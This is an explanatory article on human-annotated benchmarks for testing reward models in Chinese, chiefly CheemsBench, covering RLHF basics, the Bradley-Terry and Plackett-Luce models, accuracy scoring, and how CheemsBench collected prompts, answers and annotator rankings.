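# Human-annotated benchmarks for evaluating reward models in Chinese

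## What a reward model is and how it is tested

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt and is trained to agree with a source of preferences, usually human judgements. Developers of large language models use reward models during training to favour the kind of answer people prefer, and after training to pick the best of several candidate answers. A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of prompts and answers with labels showing which answers are better, and it measures how often a reward model agrees with those labels. The best-known early benchmarks were in English. Three benchmarks published in 2025, CheemsBench, CRBench and WritingPreferenceBench, test reward models on Chinese text against human judgement.

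### From judgements to a score

Reward models are important because they are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect preference data, which records people's choices between answers, and train a reward model on it. Third, they have the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores answers in place of human annotators, who could not read everything the language model writes during training.

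The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them rank several answers to the same prompt, and trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But the prompts were mostly English, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. There is no obvious reason to expect a reward model trained on such data to predict which answers readers of Chinese prefer.

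A reward model's mistakes also carry over to the language model trained against it. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the language model will learn to produce long answers. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best and warns of over-optimisation, in which the language model's score keeps rising while its answers stop improving.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same score without any further training of the language model. The language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model gives them scores r₁ to r_N, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.6 and 1.1, the user receives the second. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a way to use more computation when the model answers. A reward model can rank most of the candidates correctly and still do harm if it overrates one bad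 answer so much that it scores highest, because the user then receives that answer.

Annotators choose between answers, and a reward model has to turn those choices into scores. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, for the same prompt, as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

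where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Raise both scores by ten and the probability is still 73%, since only the difference counts. A score of 2.0 therefore tells a developer nothing until there is another answer to the same prompt to set beside it.

Training uses the formula in reverse, working from annotators' choices to scores. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer labelled as preferred (chosen) and one labelled as not preferred (rejected). For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), and adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Over many thousands of pairs, these adjustments push the scores of chosen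 answers above those of rejected ones.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

A reward model that outputs a number for each answer is called discriminative. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), developers usually build one by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layers, which would choose the next word, with a single linear layer that has one output. The model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It scores each answer separately, so the order in which a tester presents the answers cannot affect the scores.

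A generative reward model, also called an LLM judge, keeps its ability to generate text and gives its verdict in words. Lambert's textbook reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh factors such as accuracy, depth and relevance, disregard the length and order of the answers, explain its judgment briefly, and end with A, B or a tie. Any capable chat model can do this without further training. Developers also fine-tune language models for judging, and some of these write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

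Telling a model to ignore the order of the answers does not ensure that it will. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, therefore has each generative model judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and averages the two results. Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes twenty verdicts, whereas a discriminative model computes five scores. Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which cannot happen when each answer has a single score.

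### Accuracy on fixed answers

The most direct test of a reward model would be to train a language model with it and ask people whether they like the result. That is slow and expensive, and a bad result may be the fault of some other part of the training. A benchmark is the cheap substitute. Its builders choose the prompts, collect answers to them (usually from several language models) and record which answer in each pair is the better one. After that they freeze everything, so that every reward model meets identical pairs. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher:

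$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\,r(\text{chosen}_i) > r(\text{rejected}_i)\,\right]$$

Here N is the number of pairs, and 𝕀 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so 2.0 against 1.9 counts the same as 9 against −3. A generative model gets a point when it names the chosen answer. Random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%.

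Lambert and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released RewardBench in 2024, and it set the pattern for this kind of test. Before it, developers tended to check a reward model on data left over from earlier RLHF projects. RewardBench has nearly 3,000 English prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: ordinary chat (358), hard chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). The reasoning section pairs a correct program with a buggy one. Some hard chat items pair a good answer with a polished one that answers a slightly different question. A fifth section reuses older preference data and counts half as much in the final score, partly because Lambert and colleagues considered that data noisy.

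The half weight points to a difficulty for every human-annotated benchmark, which is that annotators can disagree about which answer is better. RewardBench's own pairs have a checkable reason why one answer is better, so Lambert and colleagues could reasonably require a good reward model to get all of them right. The older preference sets record opinions, and they put the ceiling there at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed among themselves. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% on a widely used set from Anthropic. On such data, a reward model with 70% accuracy may already be as good as the labels allow, while 70% on spotting bugs is poor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also argues that general standards such as helpfulness overlook how much preferences depend on the user. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers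 know how the labels were produced, which is why so much of the work on the Chinese benchmarks went into annotation.

RewardBench scores have risen quickly, leaving little room to tell strong models apart. The best model in the 2024 RewardBench paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, and *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists one at 95.1. Some of the test material had also leaked into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the makers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 of roughly 80,000 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

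Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in 2025. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are unpublished prompts from real users. The main format change is that a reward model must now pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

Some of that drop may come from the format rather than from harder material. A model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat three of them only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. They are surely not quite independent, but the calculation shows why comparing accuracies across formats can mislead. Unlike the other domains, Ties has questions with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. It penalises a reward model for preferring one good answer to another by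 a wide margin.

The four-answer format is closer to best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 candidate answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other fields, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The score correlated much more weakly with results from full reinforcement learning.

Most of their labels, however, are not people's preferences. For the factual questions, two language models had to agree that an answer was accurate. For the instruction-following ones, a program checked whether the answer obeyed the constraint. Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels because they consider such labels subjective. This choice is defensible for mathematics but much less so for an essay or a piece of advice, where quality depends mostly on what people think of the answer.

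### Why Chinese needed its own tests

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, argue in *Cheems* for testing reward models in Chinese. Reward model research and benchmarks had centred on English, which left it unclear whether the results held for Chinese. Existing Chinese preference datasets were often small or limited to one domain, and reward models in general relied heavily on labels produced by other models.

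*COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a large Chinese preference dataset of the same name, allows a rough check of this. It lists ten English preference datasets and six earlier Chinese ones. The Chinese sets range from 3,000 items, taken from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, to 344,000, and two are at least twice the size of UltraFeedback, a widely used English set of 64,000. Size was therefore only part of the problem. The larger gap is in quality control. The makers of seven of the ten English sets had shown that training on their data improved a model, but the makers of only one of the six Chinese sets had done so. *COIG-P* also reports that training on most of the existing Chinese sets made a model worse. The paper promotes a rival dataset, so this result deserves some caution, but it fits with what Wen and colleagues say.

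Wen and colleagues concluded that Chinese reward models needed more human supervision in their training data. The *COIG-P* team considered human annotation too costly and too inconsistent, and had language models label all of its training data. Both groups relied on people for their test sets.

CheemsBench, by Wen and colleagues, has 2,492 Chinese prompts with five answers each, which human annotators compared three at a time. CRBench, which accompanies *COIG-P*, consists of Chinese material that its makers cleaned and restructured and that people verified. WritingPreferenceBench comes from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper by ByteDance's Seed team and M-A-P, a group that also worked on *COIG-P*. It contains 1,800 human-annotated pairs of creative writing, 600 of them Chinese. Its makers screened out factual errors, bad grammar and large differences in length so that preferences would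 depend on taste.

### Which benchmarks papers report in 2026

Judging by a handful of papers from 2026, these Chinese benchmarks have been little used so far. In February, Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested their reward model on RewardBench, RM-Bench (which checks whether style or length can mislead a reward model), PPE (which consists partly of votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site) and JudgeBench. In late September, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the same university, reported results on RewardBench 2, RMB, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench. None of these benchmarks was built for Chinese. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both versions of RewardBench, and *EnGRICH* (2026), from October, reports results on RewardBench 2 and HREF, a set of human comparisons on general instructions.

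Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* drops the Ties domain from RewardBench 2 because it does not suit a judge that must choose one best answer, which leaves 1,763 prompts. *EnGRICH* averages five domains, while Malik and colleagues average six.

WritingPreferenceBench is the partial exception. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes it in its evaluation, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) takes 263 pairs from it. But two thirds of WritingPreferenceBench is English, so a paper that uses it has not necessarily tested on Chinese. Developers who care mainly about Chinese sometimes build their own test sets. *Writing-Zero* (2025), whose reward model is meant chiefly for Chinese writing, uses only the Chinese part of an existing benchmark and adds two test sets of its own, one for cultural and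 creative writing and one for lifestyle copywriting.

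## How CheemsBench gathered its prompts, responses and human judgements

A CheemsBench score measures how often a reward model agrees with the rankings one team of annotators gave to one set of answers. Wen and colleagues describe the annotators and answers partly in the main text of *Cheems* and partly in its appendices. The two accounts differ slightly on who judged what, so it is hard to tell how many people contributed to each ranking.

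### Prompts from public datasets and from users

Wen and colleagues selected the 1,146 prompts in the Open Prompt subset from eight public datasets, but do not report how many came from each. AlignBench and CLiB are general tests of Chinese language models. GAOKAO-Bench contains questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance examination. HalluQA tests whether models invent facts, and Flames tests whether their answers fit a set of values. HumanEval-XL (programming) and MathOctopus (mathematics) are multilingual. COIG-CQIA is a collection of Chinese instructions for training models.

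Public prompts can leak into training data, as happened with RewardBench, so the team added the Human Instruction subset. Its 1,346 prompts serve as an out-of-distribution test, which uses material unlike a model's training data. According to an appendix, the instructions came mainly from real queries in "production environments", meaning that people typed them into a working service. The team does not name the service or describe its users.

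The same appendix mentions a further source, "GPT-enhanced open-source data" that people then curated. The team does not explain what the enhancement involved or which prompts came from it. If any of those prompts are in the Human Instruction subset, that subset does not come entirely from real users. The abstract's description of CheemsBench as "fully human-annotated" would still be accurate, because it refers to the labels.

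Whether the Human Instruction prompts are out of distribution also depends on which reward model is being tested. The team built a training set, CheemsPreference, from 27,861 real-world instructions that it sorted in much the same way. The prompts are out of distribution for a reward model from another laboratory, but they are probably similar to the training data of a model trained on CheemsPreference.

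The team sorted the public prompts by mapping each dataset's labels by hand onto a single system with four main categories: reasoning, knowledge, language and safety. Many of the subcategories would make little sense in an English benchmark, including idioms, couplets, the continuation of classical poems and translation into Classical Chinese. The team sorted the user prompts into seven main categories: reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, understanding, creation, complex instructions and safety. Creation covers tasks such as brainstorming, imitation and polishing a draft. Neither system has a main category for programming, although HumanEval-XL consists of programming tasks.

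Wen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a Classical Chinese translation of a phrase meaning "the retainer said to him". One response keeps the meaning, another changes "said" to "asked", and a third changes the retainer to a seated guest. All three look like plausible Classical Chinese, so a reward model needs some command of the language to identify the first as the only correct one.

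### Five answers from a pool of twelve models

Wen and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, 12,460 in all, from twelve language models chosen to give a wide range of quality. Eight are open models: two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Chinese, plus InternLM2-chat-1.8b and GLM-4-9b-chat. The other four are proprietary: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues do not explain how they picked the five models for each prompt.

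The wide range of models makes some comparisons easy. Answers from a 1.8-billion-parameter model and from GPT-4-turbo are often easy for almost any reader to tell apart, whereas the candidates in best-of-N sampling all come from one model and usually differ less. On CheemsBench, a reward model could gain some credit just by recognising the style of a stronger model. None of the twelve models is newer than 2024, so the benchmark does not compare answers from more recent ones.

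Models with weak Chinese produced two faults that are rare in English benchmarks. One is code-switching, or changing language partway through an answer. A model might write 这个方案的advantage是成本低 ("the advantage of this plan is its low cost"), which is understandable but uses the English word instead of 优点. The other is garbled text, where the output breaks down into meaningless characters. The team saw both more often in the Llama models, which make up four of the twelve. They suspect the causes are the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads and writes, and too little Chinese in the training data.

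Annotators discarded such answers if substantial sections were meaningless, and kept them if the code-switching was minor and left the meaning intact. The team wanted the second kind in the benchmark because a Chinese reward model will have to score them in practice. CheemsPreference had far more answers to screen, so the team relied on automatic rules that flagged very long answers and those with too many non-Chinese symbols. The team concedes that such rules can easily reject a good answer that contains code or formulas. Human screening was therefore the better choice for the test set.

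Wen and colleagues do not define "substantial" in this rule or report how many answers the annotators discarded. Every prompt has five answers in the published statistics, so the team presumably replaced the discarded ones. The scoring scale also includes a score of 0 for answers whose text has collapsed, so annotators could apparently either discard a garbled answer or rank it last. To the extent that they discarded such answers, CheemsBench cannot show whether a reward model would give one a high score, which matters to anyone who uses a reward model in best-of-N sampling.

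### The annotators and what they looked for

The team employed 29 professional annotators, all with bachelor's degrees. Each completed about 40 triple-wise comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one about every 12 minutes. In a triple-wise comparison, one person ranks three answers to the same prompt. An average prompt and its three answers total roughly 1,500 Chinese characters, which take a few minutes to read, so annotators had time to check facts with any tools they liked. An assignment system matched prompts to annotators by category, according to their expertise and past performance.

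The total effort was modest. Five triples for each of 2,492 prompts make 12,460 tasks, or about 310 days of work for one person. A team of 29 could finish in about 11 working days, or about 22 if two people did each task, not counting discussion and review.

The guideline's three dimensions are harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. They closely match the "helpful, honest and harmless" formula common in English-language work on RLHF, and appear as "3H" in the scoring scale.

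Truthfulness means avoiding false or misleading information, especially on important decisions and sensitive topics. A truthful answer should also be accurate on technical points, give sources where possible and stay faithful to any text it summarises. Helpfulness means answering the question accurately even when it is badly worded, asking for clarification when an instruction is unclear, and leaving out redundant material.

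To judge harmlessness, annotators check for discrimination, pornographic or violent content, abusive language, violations of privacy or intellectual property, and seriously harmful advice. An answer must also adhere to "core socialist values and social ethics". The core socialist values are twelve principles, including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law, that the Chinese Communist Party put forward in 2012. Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold them since 2023, which gives companies that label data for these services a practical reason to include the phrase in their guidelines.

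Wen and colleagues do not report how often this requirement decided a comparison. It can hardly matter for an algebra problem, but it could matter for questions about history or politics, and for the safety prompts from public datasets, which have a subdivision labelled "Chinese Values". On such prompts, a reward model trained on English preferences might disagree with the annotators because it learned different political norms, even if it understands Chinese well. The accuracy figure does not separate these disagreements from errors caused by poor Chinese.

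The published guideline does not rank the three dimensions, so it does not settle whether a slightly inaccurate but very useful answer is better than a correct but unhelpful one. The team wrote separate guidelines for each type of prompt, with worked examples, to balance the dimensions, but did not print them in the paper. The paper does include the criteria the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o for labelling training data. One criterion was whether an answer used Chinese correctly. The three dimensions for human annotators contain no such rule beyond a call for clear, understandable language.

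### From scores to a ranking

Annotators gave each answer a score from 0 to 5:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Severe errors | No practical value, for example because the answer is harmful, blank, cut off, garbled or in the wrong language |
| 1 | Extremely low quality | Major or numerous errors; generally unusable |
| 2 | Below average | Obvious but not fatal faults; small parts may be usable after changes |
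| 3 | Moderate | Basically meets the user's needs, with minor errors; partly usable |
| 4 | Good | No hard errors, but no highlights; mostly usable as it stands |
| 5 | Outstanding | Excellent on all three dimensions; usable without changes |

The scale mostly measures how much of the answer a user could adopt without editing it. The lower scores depend on errors, which two careful people should usually be able to agree on. The choice between 4 and 5 depends on whether the answer has "brilliant points", which is closer to a matter of taste.

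A six-level scale leaves some answers tied, so annotators then compared answers with the same score in pairs. They marked each pair g (good) if the first answer was better, b (bad) if the second was better, or s (same) if the two were equally good. They judged these pairs by overall user preference rather than the detailed criteria. Finally, they combined everything into one ranking and checked it against the scores.

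Suppose an annotator gives five answers the scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 4, D = 3 and E = 1. Only B and D share a score, so the annotator compares only that pair. If the annotator records a tie (s), the ranking is A > C > B = D > E. If the annotator prefers B, it is A > C > B > D > E. Scoring first reduces the number of comparisons from ten to one here, but if all five answers score 3, the annotator has to make all ten.

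If annotators compare only answers with equal scores, no comparison can contradict a score, and the final check can catch little more than mistakes in assembling the ranking. The check would be more useful if annotators used it to reconsider their original scores, and Wen and colleagues do mention resolving contradictions. However, they do not state whether annotators should change the score or the comparison. An annotator could also contradict themselves within a group of tied answers, by preferring B to C, C to D and D to B, and the published guideline has no rule for that.

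Annotators also marked the passages where an answer went wrong, which gives reviewers something specific to check and makes careless judgements easier to catch.

### Checks on the annotators' work

Two annotators first judge the same prompts independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss any differences and settle them by the guideline rather than personal judgement. Cases they cannot settle go to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team, and finally to the algorithm's developers. The team had used this process on other preference data for more than six months before applying it to CheemsBench.

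After annotation, the delivery team checks 30% of the data, the operations team independently checks 30%, and researchers validate the final results. Later reviewers can reject work that earlier ones approved. The teams also agree on the right judgement for certain items and regularly mix these into the review tasks to catch reviewers who approve everything.

The reviews are single-blind, which the team presents as a compromise because it had few experienced reviewers. Presumably this means that reviewers see the original judgement before forming their own. People who see a plausible ranking first may tend to accept it, and the planted items and the threat of later rejection seem designed to counter this.

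The share of judgements that reviewers checked depends on how the two samples overlap. If each team drew its 30% at random from the whole dataset, neither team checked 49% of the judgements. If the operations team drew its sample from the judgements the delivery team had already checked, 70% went unchecked. Wen and colleagues do not make clear how the samples were drawn, and they report no results from the checks, such as the share of judgements that reviewers rejected or how well reviewers did on the planted items. Their description shows that the team took care, but it does not give enough information to estimate how many errors remain.

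### Two accounts of who judged what

In the main text, Wen and colleagues describe five tasks for each prompt. In each task, an annotator compares three of the five answers. Different annotators do the tasks independently, and an algorithm merges the results into one ranking. In the appendix, however, they describe two annotators who judge each prompt and reconcile their differences, and the example in their guideline shows one person ranking five answers. If two people each ranked all five answers and then agreed on a ranking, the algorithm would have nothing to merge.

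Several details support the main text's account. The appendix gives the annotators' daily workload in triple-wise comparisons. The team checked for position bias among its human annotators by comparing the first answer with the second, the first with the third and the second with the third, which fits people who saw three answers at a time. Around a fifth of the original human judgements also conflict with the final rankings, which would be very odd if each prompt had started from one agreed ranking.

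Annotators most likely judged triples, and the five-answer example probably comes from a guideline the company wrote for its preference data in general. It is still unclear how the double annotation worked. Two people may have judged every triple and settled on one result, in which case up to ten annotators contributed to each prompt. Alternatively, one person may have judged each triple, and the team may have counted pairs of answers that appear in more than one triple as double annotated. The team may also have double-checked only part of the data.

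The 90% requirement does not settle the matter because its unit is not stated. Two people who rank the same three answers can agree on none, one, two or all three of the pairs those answers form, so a 90% requirement on a single triple would mean complete agreement. Five answers form ten pairs, so 90% would allow one disagreement, which fits the five-answer ranking fairly well. The requirement could also apply to a whole batch of tasks, where any percentage is possible.

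How to interpret the labels depends on how the judgements were made. If five or ten people contributed to a ranking, a conflict within it may reflect a real difference of opinion. If two people had already compromised on every judgement before it reached the algorithm, the conflicts understate how much the annotators initially disagreed.

The version that Wen and colleagues published in the conference proceedings in July 2025 does not resolve this, because it contains the same two descriptions as their preprint. It adds a link to the code and data, and the first author's GitHub profile lists the repository, CheemsRM, as public. The finished rankings alone would not settle the question, but individual judgements with an anonymous code for each annotator would, since anyone could then count how many people judged each triple.

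### What agreement after discussion measures

The 90% figure is a requirement that the process enforces, not a measurement of how often people agree about Chinese answers. If two annotators start out agreeing on 65% of their judgements and talk until they agree on 90%, the higher number reflects their discussion. The initial 65% would show how far a third person who had not taken part might be expected to share their view. Wen and colleagues publish only the 90% requirement, not the rate of agreement before discussion.

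Discussion between annotators probably improves some labels a great deal. When one annotator has missed an arithmetic slip or a false date, the other can point it out, and the label they then agree on is better than a record of their first disagreement. This must be true of much of the reasoning and knowledge material in CheemsBench.

Requiring annotators to agree is harder to justify for creative writing or advice. Two people can read two poems with equal care and prefer different ones. If they have to agree, one of them gives way, perhaps to a more confident or senior colleague, and the benchmark treats the result as the right answer. A reward model that prefers the other poem then loses a point, even though one of the two readers originally preferred it too.

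The guideline makes this worse when two answers have equal scores. Annotators compare such answers by overall preference, without the detailed criteria. If two annotators disagree, they are supposed to settle it by the guideline and leave personal judgement out, but the answers already have equal scores under the guideline. Calling them the same would be consistent with those scores, and some of the ties in CheemsBench may have arisen that way.

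The procedure is defensible, because without common standards each of the 29 annotators would apply their own idea of quality, and a reward model would be trained or tested on noisy labels. Companies that build products also generally want a consistent house standard. But CheemsBench then measures agreement with a house standard, which is narrower than the human preference it was meant to capture. The planted items have the same limitation, because the teams decided among themselves what the right judgement was.

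The rate at which annotators agreed before discussion would also help readers estimate the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach, as it does for the older English preference sets. That maximum is probably higher for CheemsBench after so much reconciliation, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much higher.

### Length, position and the annotators' background

The team checked whether its annotators favoured longer answers or answers in a particular position, two well-known biases in LLM judges. To test for length bias, they grouped pairs by length difference, in steps of 200 up to 2,400, and counted how often one answer beat the other. They applied the same test to GPT-4o.

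Wen and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o both tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate. When the difference was very large, people tended to prefer the shorter one. GPT-4o generally favoured whichever answer came later, even though its prompt included an instruction in bold type to avoid position bias. Human annotators showed no significant position preference. The researchers say none of these preferences was very pronounced, but they show the results only in charts, without printed values, sample sizes or statistical tests.

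A preference for longer answers is not always a bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. Counting wins by length cannot separate that from a preference for length itself. The position result is easier to interpret for GPT-4o than for people, because the team randomised the order of the answers GPT-4o compared but does not mention doing so for people.

The average lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which the team does print, give a rough second check:

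| Data | Who judged | Preferred answer (characters) | Rejected answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsBench, Open Prompt | People | 437.5 | 454.0 |
| CheemsBench, Human Instruction | People | 437.0 | 446.4 |
| CheemsPreference, human part | People | 440.2 | 432.8 |
| CheemsPreference, GPT part | GPT-4o | 457.9 | 394.2 |

In CheemsBench, the rejected answers are slightly longer on average, by about 17 characters in one subset and 9 in the other. In the part of the training set that GPT-4o labelled, the preferred answers are longer by about 64 characters, or 16%. The two datasets have different prompts and draw on somewhat different models, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reward model probably cannot do well on CheemsBench just by favouring long answers, which is a strength of the benchmark.

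The annotators' backgrounds may matter more than either bias, but much less is known about them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not capture all regional variation in Chinese, that this group of annotators may have skewed the preferences, and that the labels may not represent other cultures and more diverse populations. They report that the 29 annotators had bachelor's degrees but give no other details about them, such as their ages, their home regions or whether any came from outside mainland China. Most Chinese adults do not have a bachelor's degree, so the group was unrepresentative in education at least.

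Regional differences can change which answer is correct. The word 土豆 means potato in mainland China, but many people in Taiwan use it for peanut. If a question asks about cooking 土豆, a mainland annotator would probably mark an answer about peanuts as wrong, while an annotator from Taiwan might rank it first. Two annotators from the same region would not discover this difference by discussing the answers.

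## Comparing two, three or five responses at a time

Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs, and annotators can compare the answers two, three or five at a time. Larger sets mean fewer tasks and less rereading, but if one person ranks all five answers in a single sitting, there is no second judgment to check the ranking against. Wen and colleagues chose sets of three. They write that collecting five answers and comparing them over several rounds matches the way developers use reward models and reduces noise in the preferences. They do not report testing sets of three against pairs or full rankings.

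### The ring of five triples

Wen and colleagues describe the three answers in each of the five tasks as "adjacent" but do not list the tasks. The answers appear to form a ring, with answer 5 next to answer 1. A row from 1 to 5 would give only three sets of neighbours (123, 234 and 345), and the ring adds 451 and 512. A diagram in the paper supports this inference. It gives example rankings for 123, 234, 451 and 512, followed by an ellipsis, with only 345 missing.

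| Answers in the task | Neighbouring pairs | Remaining pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1–2, 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2–3, 3–4 | 2–4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3–4, 4–5 | 3–5 |
| 4, 5, 1 | 4–5, 5–1 | 4–1 |
| 5, 1, 2 | 5–1, 1–2 | 5–2 |

The five tasks produce 15 judgements and cover all ten pairs. Annotators judge each neighbouring pair twice and each of the other five pairs once. Four triples could cover every pair (123, 145, 234 and 235, for example), but annotators would then judge 2–3 three times and every other pair once. The ring spreads the work evenly, with each answer appearing in three tasks. If annotators saw the answers in the order listed in the table, each answer also appeared once each in first, second and third place, which would help cancel out position bias.

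The team's numbering of the answers alone determines which pairs get a second judgement, so an easy comparison may get two judgements while a very close one gets one.

### Which mistakes show up

Someone who ranks answer 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 has also ranked 1 above 3, so contradictions can arise only between ranked triples. The simplest is a disagreement over a neighbouring pair, as in the diagram, where one annotator calls answers 2 and 3 equal and another puts 3 above 2.

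The rankings from three tasks can also form a cycle. For example, the annotator for 123 might put 1 above 2, the annotator for 234 might put 2 above 4, and the annotator for 451 might put 4 above 1. Each ranking is consistent on its own, but no overall ranking can satisfy all three, so Wen and colleagues needed an algorithm to handle such cases.

Conflicts should be common even among careful annotators. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators judged 300 pairs of answers, with a tie as a third option, and their agreement was nearly 80%. At that rate, the five pairs with two judgements would produce an average of one disagreement per prompt. If disagreements were independent, about two thirds of prompts would have at least one (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%).

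Suppose the five answers have a true order, and an annotator swaps two that are adjacent in it. If nobody else judges that pair, the judgements still form a consistent ranking, so the mistake goes undetected. Since half of the ten pairs get a single judgement, on average two of the four adjacent pairs for each prompt depend on one person.

When one person ranks all five answers, the preferences in that ranking cannot conflict, however careless it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests how much inconsistency a ranking can hide. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the participants were judging how a model used its memory of a user, which is partly a matter of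 taste. People are probably more consistent when judging answers to a mathematics problem.

### What each design costs

An average CheemsBench prompt has about 190 characters and an average answer about 445, which gives the reading load of each design for one prompt:

| Design | Tasks | Characters to read | Judgements on pairs | Pairs with more than one judgement | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
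| Each pair once | 10 | 10,800 | 10 | 0 | Cycles |
| Ring of five triples | 5 | 7,600 | 15 | 5 | Disagreements and cycles |
| One person ranks all five | 1 | 2,400 | 10 | 0 | None |
| Two people each rank all five | 2 | 4,800 | 20 | 10 | Disagreements |

The ring is clearly better than ten separate pairs because it takes less reading and gives more judgements. It compares less well with two full rankings by different people, which need about a third less reading and give every pair a second judgement. But the ring brings in up to five people's opinions instead of two, and each person has only three answers to keep in mind. Whether these advantages are worth the extra reading depends on how hard people find it to rank five long answers at once.

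The triples for the whole benchmark come to about 312 annotator-days, or twice that if two people did every task. Wen and colleagues also used this protocol for the 3,260 prompts in the human-labelled part of their training set, which adds roughly 400 annotator-days at five triples per prompt. For the larger part of the training set, GPT-4o compared every pair, presumably because the extra reading costs little when a language model does it.

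At 12 minutes per triple, the annotators spent about four minutes per answer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to a difficult question, or three and a half minutes per answer. Time therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of answers people read, although the two projects differ in language and instructions. At four minutes per answer, judging ten separate pairs for every CheemsBench prompt would take about 415 days, and one full ranking per prompt would take about 104. The estimate for ranking is probably too low, because each additional answer must also be compared with all the others.

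With the same 312 days of work, annotators could compare one pair of responses for each of about 18,700 prompts, seven and a half times as many as CheemsBench has. This would let a benchmark cover far more subjects. But each label would be one person's opinion, and there would be no conflicting judgements on the same prompt to reveal errors.

### Rankings of four to nine answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt to speed up the work. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, but the pairs from one ranking were strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on the same text eight times in one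 pass. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Because the pairs are correlated, 36 pairs from one ranking give much less information than 36 separate judgements, and the three pairs from a CheemsBench triple also give less than three separate judgements.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings like these. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three answers:

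$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}$$

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking A first is 67% and of then picking B is 73%, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. The probabilities of the six possible rankings add up to 100%, so a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, has zero probability.

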